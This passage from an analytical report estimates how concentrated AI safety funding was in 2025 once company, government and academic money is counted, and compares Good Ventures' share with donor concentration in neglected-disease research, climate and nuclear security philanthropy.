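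Some companies give credits instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models, to people doing safety research on models whose weights are public. Suppose a researcher receives the full $50,000, uses $30,000 of it and would otherwise have bought only $10,000 worth. There are at least four defensible values for this grant:

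| Basis | Value |
|---|---|
| Credits awarded, at list price | $50,000 |
| Credits used, at list price | $30,000 |
| Cost of providing the credits used, at 55 cents per dollar of sales | $16,500 |
| What the researcher would have spent | $10,000 |

The 55 cents is Anthropic's compute cost per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, and is only an illustration. The company's cost is the best figure to use when totaling what funders gave, because cash grants are also counted at their cost to the donor. If the company has more customers than it can serve, though, its cost is the full $30,000 in lost sales. The last row is more useful for measuring a researcher's dependence on the company. The choice between these figures has little effect on the field's total, since 100 full awards at list price would come to $5 million, less than 1% of the 2025 total.

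A compiler can value free access to a released model in the same way, by multiplying the amount used by the public price. Access to an unreleased model, or to one without its safeguards, has no public price. The compiler could use the price of the most similar released model and mark the value as a guess, after checking that the company hasn't already counted the same compute as internal safety work.

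### The largest funder's share with companies included

The table below adds internal company spending to the philanthropic total of $554 million for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving directed $400 million. Each of the last two rows adds to the one above it.

| Company spending included | Companies ($m) | Combined total ($m) | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 554 | 72% |
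| McAleese's 2023 estimate | 32 | 586 | 68% |
| Narrow headcount | 51 | 605 | 66% |
| Broad headcount | 224 | 778 | 51% |
| Plus Anthropic's safety compute, with r at 50% | 444 | 998 | 40% |
| Plus OpenAI's safety compute, at Anthropic's rate | 954 | 1,508 | 27% |

The last two rows count a little compute twice, because McAleese's doubling of wages already covers some of it. Multiplying wages by MIRI's ratio of 1.6 instead of 2 would lower the staff costs by a fifth and barely change the shares.

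Coefficient Giving's share drops below half once companies spend more than $246 million on safety. Good Ventures' share drops below half once they spend more than $86 million, if other donors supplied a fifth of the money Coefficient Giving directed. Coefficient Giving's share is 53% with the narrow headcount and 41% with the broad one, so the claim that one donor supplies more than half holds only with the narrow headcount.

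Manifund's November figures for 2026 total about $1.85 billion, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving accounts for 54% of that total. Adding the broad headcount would reduce its share to 48%, and also adding Anthropic's safety compute, at $537 million, would reduce it to 38%.

Whether a company was the largest single funder in 2025 depends on compute. OpenAI's 200 safety staff cost $120 million at the 2023 rate of $600,000 each, and would have to cost $2 million each to match Coefficient Giving. That is high but not absurd. Anthropic's expenses other than compute in the first half of 2026 were about $3 million a year per employee, although that includes costs such as marketing and legal bills.

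With compute included, Anthropic could have passed Coefficient Giving in 2025 if research took up at least 68% of its compute bill. That assumes Anthropic employed all of the roughly 170 people in Olson's count who weren't at OpenAI or xAI. If it had only 40 safety staff, research would have needed to take up 85% of the bill. OpenAI would have been well ahead, at $630 million, if it gave safety the same fraction of its research compute as Anthropic did. So a company may well have been the largest funder of safety work in 2025, but the public figures don't establish it.

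### Disclosures that would narrow the range

Estimates of what AI companies spent on safety in 2025 range from $51 million to $954 million, a factor of almost 19. More than half of the high estimate is OpenAI's safety compute, based on the assumption that 6% of its compute spending went to safety, a share taken from a different company. If the true share was between 1% and 10%, OpenAI's safety compute cost between $85 million and $850 million. Learning the true share from OpenAI would therefore improve the estimates more than better headcounts would.

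We still need to know how much of Anthropic's compute bill goes to research. A dollar figure for safety spending, with a definition of what it includes, would be better, but The Indian Express reports that the draft prospectus had none. Anthropic plans to publish its compute percentages regularly and let outside evaluators monitor them, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. An average over a whole year would be far more useful than another sample week, because one large training run could change a single week's percentage.

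Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. Sorting those postings by a written definition of safety work would show whether safety teams are growing as fast as the rest of each company, though not how many people already work on them.

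## Adding government and academic research money

Governments and universities also pay for AI safety research, and most of that money never appears in donors' records. Good Ventures' 2025 share is 41% when company safety staff are counted broadly, and adding rough estimates of government and academic money lowers it to about 33%. The government estimate is fairly reliable because departments publish their budgets. The academic estimate could range from $1 million to several hundred million, depending mostly on a single assumption.

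### Public programmes

A government programme's funding can be measured as the sum a minister announces, the budget for a given year, or the grants that reach outside researchers. These figures differ widely for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the government.

The UK's science department, DSIT (2025), planned to give AISI £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four. It describes the later figures as enough to maintain current operations, and says final spending may differ from its plans. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury then promised an additional £120 million, which techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists among the measures in the October 2026 Budget.

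The Treasury didn't say over what period the £120 million would be spent. It would raise AISI's budget to £90 million a year if spread evenly over four years, or to £180 million for a single year if spent all at once. The same problem arose in 2023, when the government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI. A commenter on McAleese's funding post counted it as $20 million a year, noting that the number of years was unclear.

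Counting the whole 2026 package would also overstate AI safety funding. techUK puts the total for AI security at over £415 million, but this includes £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence. Much of the money in those two categories pays for using AI against other threats, not for making AI safe. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million of model credits, which are neither cash nor government money.

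Most of AISI's budget pays for its own work. DSIT reports in its accounts for 2025/26 that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models. Outsiders can apply for three smaller pots:

- The Alignment Project started with over £15 million and has awarded over £27 million, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million.
- AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announces 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for protecting critical infrastructure and other systems that society relies on, so at most £4 million.
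- A Challenge Fund for security research has £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

The three total about £36 million. If AISI had paid for all of this from its budgets for 2025/26 and 2026/27, grants would be 29% of the £126 million. The true percentage is lower because other organisations paid for part of the Alignment Project.

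*The Alignment Project*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), names 15 backers besides AISI. Two of them, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, already have rows in the 2025 philanthropic table, and the UK research agency ARIA has its own budget. Adding the full £27 million to a total that includes these funders would count their contributions twice. A compiler could also mistakenly credit OpenAI's gift to Renaissance Philanthropy, another of the 15, which administers the gift according to Business Today. OpenAI said its money would not affect which projects received grants, so OpenAI is the donor and AISI's programme is the grantmaker.

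ARIA, which funds ambitious research that might fail, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme aims to use groups of AI agents to model critical systems and verify mathematically that they are safe. ARIA's *Funded projects* reports £59 million for the programme and lists teams at universities and elsewhere, some of which have finished. Assuming the money is spread over four years, that is about £15 million a year. Counting ARIA's whole budget, £184 million in 2025/26, would overstate its contribution about twelvefold.

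Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute in its 2024 spending law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation replaced the institute in 2025. Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years (about US$7 million a year) for a Canadian AI safety institute. The EU's AI Office enforces the EU's AI law, so a large part of its budget pays for regulation, but it also buys some research from outside groups, including METR.

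The table converts pounds to dollars at $1.34 per pound, the rate implied by OpenAI's gift of $7.5 million (£5.6 million). The 2025 column contains budgets and annual averages, not audited spending.

| Programme | Announced | Estimate for 2025 ($m) | For outside researchers | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66m for 2025/26, £60m a year afterwards, £120m extra | 88 | About £36m, partly from other funders | Alignment Project closed to applications |
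| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59m | 20 | Most of it | Cybersecurity call open in September 2026 |
| US National Science Foundation's safety programme | $20m, including $5m from Open Philanthropy | 4 | All of it | Archived |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10m for its predecessor in 2024 | 10 | Unknown | Replaced the earlier institute |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years | 7 | Some, including through the Alignment Project | Backs the Alignment Project |
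| EU AI Office | No separate safety figure | — | Contracts | Has a contract with METR |
| **Total** | | **129** | | |

AISI accounts for 68% of this total. It would be the second-largest funder in the 2025 philanthropic table, ahead of Longview, so including government money mainly adds one large funder.

### The National Science Foundation case

Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to award for research on the safety of machine learning systems in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Adding up both organisations' grants therefore counts that $5 million twice.

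| Method | Open Philanthropy ($m) | US government ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add both organisations' grants | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Leave out Open Philanthropy's gift | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Split NSF's grants by source | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The last row, which uses look-through attribution, is the correct one.

For 2024, McAleese lists $10 million from NSF and $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the NSF money, and the $63.6 million doesn't already include that $2.5 million, counting it under Open Philanthropy instead of NSF raises Open Philanthropy's share of his total from 57% to 59%.

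A table of grantmakers should list the whole $20 million under the National Science Foundation (NSF). Under NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, NSF would make the award decisions, while Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures would only observe the review process. The gift is therefore a rare case of the largest donor paying for AI safety grants without choosing which ones to fund.

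The $20 million was planned spending, subject to available funds. National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* announces awards to 11 projects. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year, so these were probably the first year's. If the second year's awards came to $10 million, Open Philanthropy paid for 24% of the programme. If NSF made no more awards and used the full gift, Open Philanthropy paid for 46%. The projects last up to three or four years, so the table of public programmes spreads the government's $15 million over four years.

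The programme also covers more than the extreme risks in McAleese's definition. Its 11 projects include work on power grids, robots and self-driving cars, and only two project descriptions focus on generative AI. If only those two fitted a narrow definition and each received an average award, about $2 million of the $10.9 million would count. Open Philanthropy classified its whole $5 million as addressing potential risks from advanced AI, so using the funder's label gives a very different total.

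### Discounting a large research budget

Universities rarely record how much they spend on AI safety. One way to estimate it is to start with a large research budget and keep only the relevant part:

academic contribution = B × a × d

where B is the budget, a is the fraction spent on topics related to safety, and d is a discount for how closely that work bears on the risks in question.

McAleese cites one such estimate, that academia contributes about as much to AI safety as effective altruist funders do. The argument is that universities do a great deal of research on transparency, robustness and safe reinforcement learning (training systems by trial and error without dangerous mistakes). The budget for this research is so large that the contribution remains large even after a heavy discount for being only loosely related to advanced AI.

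The budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, shows how sensitive this is. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, or about $536 million a year, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The table uses two purely illustrative assumptions, that a tenth of this money goes to safety-related topics and that academic AI budgets worldwide are ten times as large as UKRI's. The last column adds the worldwide amount to the $554 million of philanthropic funding in 2025, of which Good Ventures supplied about $320 million.

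| Discount factor d | UKRI alone ($m) | Ten such budgets ($m) | Good Ventures' share of philanthropy plus academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 5 | 57% |
| 10% | 5 | 54 | 53% |
| 50% | 27 | 268 | 39% |
| 100% | 54 | 536 | 29% |

Good Ventures' share falls below half once d exceeds 16%. Two people who agree on every budget can therefore disagree about whether one donor supplies the majority, because one thinks research on robust image classifiers is a fifth as relevant as alignment research and the other thinks a tenth.

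The comparison with effective altruist funders also goes out of date quickly. With these budgets, academia would have matched the roughly $80 million of philanthropic funding counted for 2023 at a discount factor of 15%. Matching the 2025 total would take a factor of more than 100%, so the academic budgets would be too small even if counted in full.

The fraction a is uncertain too. In 2022 UKRI announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI. McAleese lists seven priority areas, including health, agriculture, defence, and responsible and trustworthy AI. If the money was split equally, responsible and trustworthy AI received £16.7 million, or about £4.2 million a year over four years. With a discount factor of 10%, the safety contribution is £0.4 million a year, so only a tiny part of the announced money counts as safety funding.

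McAleese's range for academic funding is $220,000 to $64 million a year. The low end covers only academics connected to effective altruism, and the high end includes other academics. He settled on about $1 million, which he called conservative, because he believed most academic AI safety groups were funded by donors such as Open Philanthropy. He is right to exclude that money because it is already in the donors' totals. But $1 million would pay for very few researchers, so it is probably too low for independent academic funding worldwide.

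The discount factor, d, mixes two ideas. It can mean the fraction of a budget that pays for safety work, which a compiler has to judge for any grant. It can also mean how useful the work is for safety, which the philanthropic total doesn't measure. Another commenter on McAleese's post thought that some safety research, such as interpretability, might even increase the danger, which would make the factor negative. If academic money is discounted for usefulness, philanthropic money has to be as well. Suppose academia spends $500 million on related topics and d is 10%. Academia then supplies 8% of the combined total if the $554 million of philanthropy is counted in full. If philanthropic grants are on average only half as useful as the best safety work, counting them at half their value raises academia's share to 15%.

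### Counting papers

The other method starts with research output:

academic contribution = P × f × c

where P is the number of academic safety papers published in a year, f is the fraction of their cost that no donor or company has already paid, and c is the average cost of a paper.

The NSF awards give a rough value for c. They average $991,000, so a project that produces ten papers spends about $99,000 on each. Projects could easily produce half or twice as many papers, which would make the cost per paper about $198,000 or $50,000. Grants also leave out some costs that universities pay, such as part of a professor's salary.

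The choice of search terms has a larger effect. Suppose a search for papers that explicitly mention AI safety finds 200 in a year, while a search that also includes robustness, transparency and safe reinforcement learning finds 5,000. At $99,000 each, the first set would cost $20 million and the second $495 million. If outside donors and companies had already paid 40% of the cost, the totals would fall to $12 million and $297 million. Widening the search has the same effect as raising the discount factor, so counting papers still requires a judgement about which research is relevant.

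It does make that judgement easier to check. Two people can read the same sample of 200 papers and compare their decisions, which they can't do with a percentage of a national budget. Papers also often name their funders. NSF required researchers in its safety programme to acknowledge support from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as well as from NSF, so a compiler could identify jointly funded work from the papers. When a paper has authors at both a university and a company, the compiler should split its cost between them, because the company's salaries may already be in the company estimate.

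A third rough estimate comes from counting researchers. McAleese found over 200 people with the tag "AI Safety" on their Google Scholar profiles in 2023, many of them at companies or nonprofits. If half were academics and each cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $20 million, the same as the estimate for the 200 papers in the narrow search. This estimate leaves out people who do relevant research without using the tag, and it includes some who are paid by donors.

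### The 2025 share with every source included

The table below shows Good Ventures' share of the total as each source of money is added. The middle estimate assumes that other donors supplied a fifth of Coefficient Giving's AI safety money. It uses the broad headcount for companies, excludes their safety compute, and uses the top of McAleese's range for academia.

| Money included | Amount added ($m) | Total ($m) | Good Ventures' share | Range |
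|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy alone | 554 | 554 | 58% | 48–73% |
| Plus companies | 224 (51–954) | 778 | 41% | 18–67% |
| Plus governments | 129 (88–200) | 907 | 35% | 16–58% |
| Plus academia | 64 (1–554) | 971 | 33% | 12–58% |

All the ranges use a philanthropic total of $554 million. The low end of each range combines the lowest Good Ventures share from the first row with the largest amounts from the other sources, and the high end combines the highest share with the smallest amounts. The lower limit for governments is AISI's budget alone, while the $200 million upper limit is a judgement that leaves room for the EU and other countries. The upper limit for academia assumes that it matches all of philanthropy. The extremes are possible but unlikely.

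Adding company money lowers the middle estimate by 17 percentage points, compared with 6 for government money and 2 for academic money. The choice of academic estimate could still matter a lot. If academic funding did match philanthropic funding, the last row's middle estimate would be 22% instead of 33%.

On one reading of these figures, people overstate how concentrated AI safety funding is. Good Ventures pays for about a third of the work in the widest total, so one couple probably doesn't pay for most of the world's AI safety research. Most of the work would continue if the foundation stopped giving. Governments also pay for work that donors can't easily replace, since AISI has priority access to leading models and a hundred technical staff whose jobs don't depend on philanthropy.

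A nonprofit looking for a grant can't apply for the money AISI spends on salaries or Anthropic spends on compute. A total limited to money open to outsiders would include the $554 million of philanthropy, AISI's three grant programmes, Safeguarded AI and the government's part of the NSF programme. The public programmes and their partners add only about $72 million, even if AISI's three programmes are counted in full in one year. Good Ventures supplies 51% of the resulting $626 million total, and Coefficient Giving directs 64%.

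Adding the $64 million for academia reduces those shares to 46% and 58%. That money is open to university researchers, but policy and advocacy groups usually can't get it, so funding is more concentrated for them than for academics, even though the total includes both.

Public grants can also stop for reasons unrelated to an applicant's work. NSF has archived its safety programme. When the Alignment Project made its first awards in February 2026, the UK government promised a second round that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer more academic grants. A research group that lost Good Ventures' support this year would have found fewer public programmes to apply to than the 2025 total suggests.

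## Comparing AI safety with other fields that depend on philanthropy

Good Ventures gave an estimated 58% of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025. Other charitable causes also depend heavily on one foundation. Figures from those fields can show whether AI safety is unusual, but only if they measure the same thing.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Comparisons should use the same index for every field, which in practice means the top share, because few fields publish enough data to calculate an HHI. They should also count only philanthropic money and compare donors with donors, not with grantmakers. The Gates Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation choose their own grants, so each is both a donor and a grantmaker. In AI safety, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving split those roles, so the Gates Foundation's share should be compared with Good Ventures' 58%, not with the 72% that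 Coefficient Giving directs.

The fields compared should also be similarly broad, because a donor that gives a small share of a broad field's funding may give a much larger share in one part of it. Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019) counts $435.4 million of foundation grants for peace and security in 2017. MacArthur gave $26.0 million of that, or 6%. Nuclear issues received $48.1 million of the total. Longley's *Carnegie Corporation of New York Among Nuclear Security Funders* (2020) reports that MacArthur had spent about $20 million a year on nuclear work since 2015, which would be 42% of the nuclear money.

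Size and age matter too. One new foundation can transform a $20 million field but barely changes a $5 billion one.

### Neglected diseases and climate

Neglected diseases, such as malaria and tuberculosis, mainly affect people in poorer countries, so drug companies have little commercial reason to study them. The yearly G-FINDER survey tracks spending on research into new drugs, vaccines and tests for these diseases. According to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), the Gates Foundation supplied 83% of the philanthropic money in 2023. Impact Global Health puts the philanthropic total at $929 million, so the foundation gave about $771 million and all other philanthropists gave about $158 million. The effective number of donors was about 1.4, regardless of how the other donors split their share.

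Governments supplied 63% of all funding that year, so philanthropy supplied at most 37%, since companies also pay for research. Devex's *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns* gives total spending of $3.2 billion for 2016. If the total was the same in 2023, philanthropy supplied 29% of it and the Gates Foundation 24%.

The G-FINDER survey has many features that the tracking of AI safety funding lacks. Policy Cures Research, which has run the survey, tries to reach every important public, private and philanthropic organisation in the field, and each year it publishes a document that defines what counts. Participants include funders, research institutions and partnerships that develop new products, so the survey can collect data from both those who give grants and those who receive them. It has covered every year since 2007, and its reports adjust some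 trends for changes in who took part. Policy Cures Research's *Introduction to the G-FINDER project* names the Gates Foundation as the survey's funder. The field's largest donor is therefore paying for the data that show its own share, and Coefficient Giving could do the same for AI safety.

The ClimateWorks Foundation's yearly reports give good totals but not the share that comes from the largest donors. *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024) combines data from over 90 climate foundations with tax filings, websites and other organisations' databases, and checks for double counting. It counts payments where possible, so a $50 million gift spread over ten years adds $5 million a year. If a grant's length is unknown, it counts the full amount in the first year. The AI safety totals mostly count commitments instead.

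Counted this way, foundations gave at least $4.8 billion to climate mitigation in 2023. Esmaeili and colleagues estimate that individuals gave another $5 billion to $11 billion, but they base this on market research rather than records of gifts. The latest total is $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion for 2024, from ClimateWorks Foundation's *Funding trends 2026*.

In climate philanthropy, the best clue to the largest donor's share is the Bezos Earth Fund's giving in 2020. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Less Than 2 Percent of Global Giving Goes to Curb Climate Change* (2021) reports that ClimateWorks estimated climate giving that year at $6 billion to $10 billion, excluding nearly $800 million from the fund. Adding that money to the total puts the fund's share of all climate giving at 7% to 12%.

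The fund's share of foundation money alone was higher. ClimateWorks now estimates foundation giving at $2.3 billion for 2020, so the fund supplied 35% if that estimate includes its gifts and 26% if it doesn't. Spreading the gifts over several years would lower both percentages. A single foundation would have needed to give about $2.8 billion in 2023 to match Good Ventures' 58%. The Rockefeller Foundation's $1 billion pledge over five years, one of the larger recent climate commitments, averages $200 million a year.

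### Nuclear security before and after MacArthur left

MacArthur announced in 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear security after a final $30 million in grants. Estimates of its earlier share of the field's philanthropic funding vary widely.

| Period | MacArthur ($m) | All nuclear philanthropy ($m) | MacArthur's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020, yearly average | 15 | 47 | 32% |
| 2017 | About 20 | 48.1, or 72.9 in another version | 42% or 27% |
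| 2018 | About 20 | 37, or 83.7 in another version | 54% or 24% |
| 2021 | Not published | 27.2 | Nearly 60% |

The first row comes from *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022). Toma directed the Peace and Security Funders Group, whose grants database is the source of most of these totals. The $15 million average is consistent with the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, which reports $100 million in grants between 2015 and 2020.

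The alternative totals for 2017 and 2018, and the total for 2021, come from *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question that reproduces them from the group's funding map. The map's total for 2018 is more than twice the one in the published index. Late entries are a likely reason, as they are for Coefficient Giving's database, though a change in categories could also explain the difference.

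The 60% figure for MacArthur's share in 2021 may therefore be too high. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger* (2022) gave that figure nine months after the year ended, when other funders' grants may still have been missing. According to the article, less than 1% of peace and security funding went to nuclear issues, although the index for 2017 shows 11%. The seven-year average of 32% is the safest figure for MacArthur's share.

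What happened to concentration afterwards is partly a matter of arithmetic. If the largest funder leaves and everyone else gives the same amount as before, the new top share is

s₂ / (1 − s₁)

where s₁ and s₂ are the old shares of the largest and second-largest funders. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, another large foundation, planned about $8 million of nuclear grants in 2020. Taking that as 17% of the $47 million average, MacArthur's exit would cut the top share from 32% to 25%. With the 2021 figures, it would raise the top share from nearly 60% to about 73%, because only about $11 million of that year's money came from anyone else.

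Longview expected to give about $10 million a year in new money, which would change the top share to 24% on the seven-year average and 48% on the 2021 figures. No published total seems to exist for the years since MacArthur's last grants, so the actual share is unknown.

By April 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York described itself as the largest private funder of work to reduce nuclear dangers (*New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2025). It promised up to $4 million, or 39%, of the consortium's $10.2 million, but that is its share of one joint fund, not of the whole field's funding.

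### Farmed animal welfare and biosecurity

These two causes would be useful comparisons because effective altruist donors support both as well as AI safety. Neither seems to have a published top share based on a regular survey. Anyone calculating one would have to use grant lists and would face the same problems with late entries, regranting and unnamed donors.

Biosecurity is also hard to define. If it includes only work to prevent engineered pandemics, its largest donor could be different than if it also includes vaccines and disease surveillance, where large health foundations are active.

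Even with good figures, biosecurity and animal welfare would not provide two independent comparisons. Coefficient Giving has a biosecurity fund, and Good Ventures has long supported animal welfare, so Good Ventures may be the largest donor to both causes. If it is, the comparisons would reflect one couple's giving more than how philanthropy usually works in small fields.

### Where AI safety falls

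The table lists the fields in order of their largest donor's share of philanthropic money.

| Field and year | Philanthropic total ($m) | Largest donor's share | Philanthropy's part of all spending | Data quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected disease research, 2023 | 929 | 83% (Gates) | At most 37% | Good: yearly survey with a written scope |
| AI safety, 2025 | 554 | 58% (Good Ventures; range 48–73%) | About 57% (range 24–80%) | Fair: hand-made list, donors partly assumed |
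| Nuclear security, 2014–2020 average | 47 | 32% (MacArthur) | No comparable figure | Fair: grants database, totals vary by version |
| Peace and security, 2017 | 435 | 13% (Howard G. Buffett Foundation) | Unknown | Fair: same database |
| Climate mitigation, 2020 | 6,800–10,800 | 7–12%, if Bezos Earth Fund was largest | Unknown | Good for foundations, weak for individuals |
| Farmed animal welfare | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No survey found |
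| Biosecurity | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No survey found |

AI safety funding is more concentrated than funding in every field here except neglected disease research, and this ranking doesn't depend on the borderline grants. Good Ventures' share falls only from 58% to 54% if we count Coefficient Giving's main AI fund and leave out Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. Even the low end of the range for Good Ventures' share, 48%, is well above MacArthur's average.

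The gap in donor concentration between the top two fields, AI safety and neglected disease research, closes when all funding is counted, not only philanthropy. Good Ventures and the Gates Foundation dominate philanthropy in their respective fields. But Good Ventures supplied only about 33% of the broadest total for AI safety funding, which includes company, government and academic money, and the Gates Foundation supplied at most 31% of all funding for neglected disease research.

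Nuclear security has no funding total that can fairly be compared with AI safety's. Toma contrasts about $42 million of private giving with $63.4 billion a year from the US government, but much of the government money pays for the weapons themselves. Counting it all as nuclear security funding would be like counting everything AI companies spend on building models as AI safety funding.

### Are small, young fields always concentrated?

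The largest donor's share of AI safety funding could be high simply because the field is small and new, since a field's first funder will have a high share until others arrive. Comparing AI safety with climate can't test this explanation, because the climate total is more than ten times as large. The next table compares each field with AI safety in the year when their funding totals were closest.

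| Other field | Its total ($m) | Its top share | AI safety in the matching year | AI safety total ($m) | AI safety top share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security, 2014–2020 | 47 | 32% | 2019 | 40 | About 75% |
| Peace and security, 2017 | 435 | 13% | 2025 | 554 | 58% |
| Neglected disease research, 2023 | 929 | 83% | 2025 | 554 | 58% |

The 75% for 2019 is Open Philanthropy's share, used here as a proxy for Good Ventures' share. Funding for nuclear security, another small field, was less concentrated, which suggests that small fields aren't always this concentrated. The gap is much smaller, though, if the highest estimates for MacArthur are right.

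Peace and security is the field closest to AI safety's present size. The index lists its ten largest funders, who gave 59% of the money. That is enough to bound the HHI between 0.045 and 0.057, so the effective number of funders was between 18 and 22, compared with about two for AI safety.

Part of that difference arises because the index covers 24 issues, from cybersecurity to gender equality. The index also lists the legal entities of the Open Society Foundations separately, which makes concentration look lower than it is. But it counts the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hosts many people's donor-advised funds, as one funder, which makes concentration look higher.

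AI safety funding rose about fourteenfold between the 2019 and 2025 estimates, but the share directed by its largest funder, Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient Giving), fell only slightly, from about 75% to 72%. Neglected-disease research shows that a field can pass $900 million a year and still get most of its philanthropic money from one foundation.

The effect of a field's age on donor concentration is harder to test, because nobody seems to have published donor shares for nuclear security's early years, but a count of foundations gives some indication. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) repeats a MacArthur executive's finding that 75 foundations made grants for international security in 1984, just as the large programmes at Carnegie and MacArthur were starting. By 1994 only 25 did. That count covers more than nuclear work, and one donor can dominate a field that has dozens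 of small funders. Still, the number of funders fell by two thirds as the field aged, so time alone won't necessarily bring AI safety more donors.

The objection is still partly right, because in a field with only a few million dollars in funding, one gift can determine the largest donor's share, as Musk's did for AI safety in 2015. Small size explains the early figures much better than it explains those for 2025.

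### Concentration and its effects

When the MacArthur Foundation was winding down several large programmes, grantees told Inside Philanthropy that nuclear security faced the most acute difficulties, partly because it had so few other funders (*MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*). This is the best evidence here that losing a donor does more damage to a field that depends on only a few.

It is still weak evidence about cause, because grantees also cited the war in Ukraine and other instability. Persbo and Seyle attribute the longer decline to several causes, including funders' belief that arms control had stalled and a shift of attention to terrorism and civil wars.

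Demand for money in the field is high. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the new consortium's first round awarded $5.4 million out of more than $68 million in promising proposals, about 8%. Without the same figure from before MacArthur left, nobody can tell how much of that shortage its departure caused.

A field's problems may also cause its funding to be concentrated instead of resulting from it, because a field that most donors find unattractive can be left with only one. The largest donor's share can fall even as the field loses money. If the Gates Foundation had cut its 2023 giving to the $158 million that all other philanthropists gave, its share would have dropped from 83% to 50%, and research on neglected diseases would have lost $613 million.

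Separating these explanations would require yearly top shares for dozens of fields, including some that lost their largest donor and some that didn't, and a measure of how well each field's work went. Of the surveys here, only G-FINDER comes close to providing the yearly top shares.
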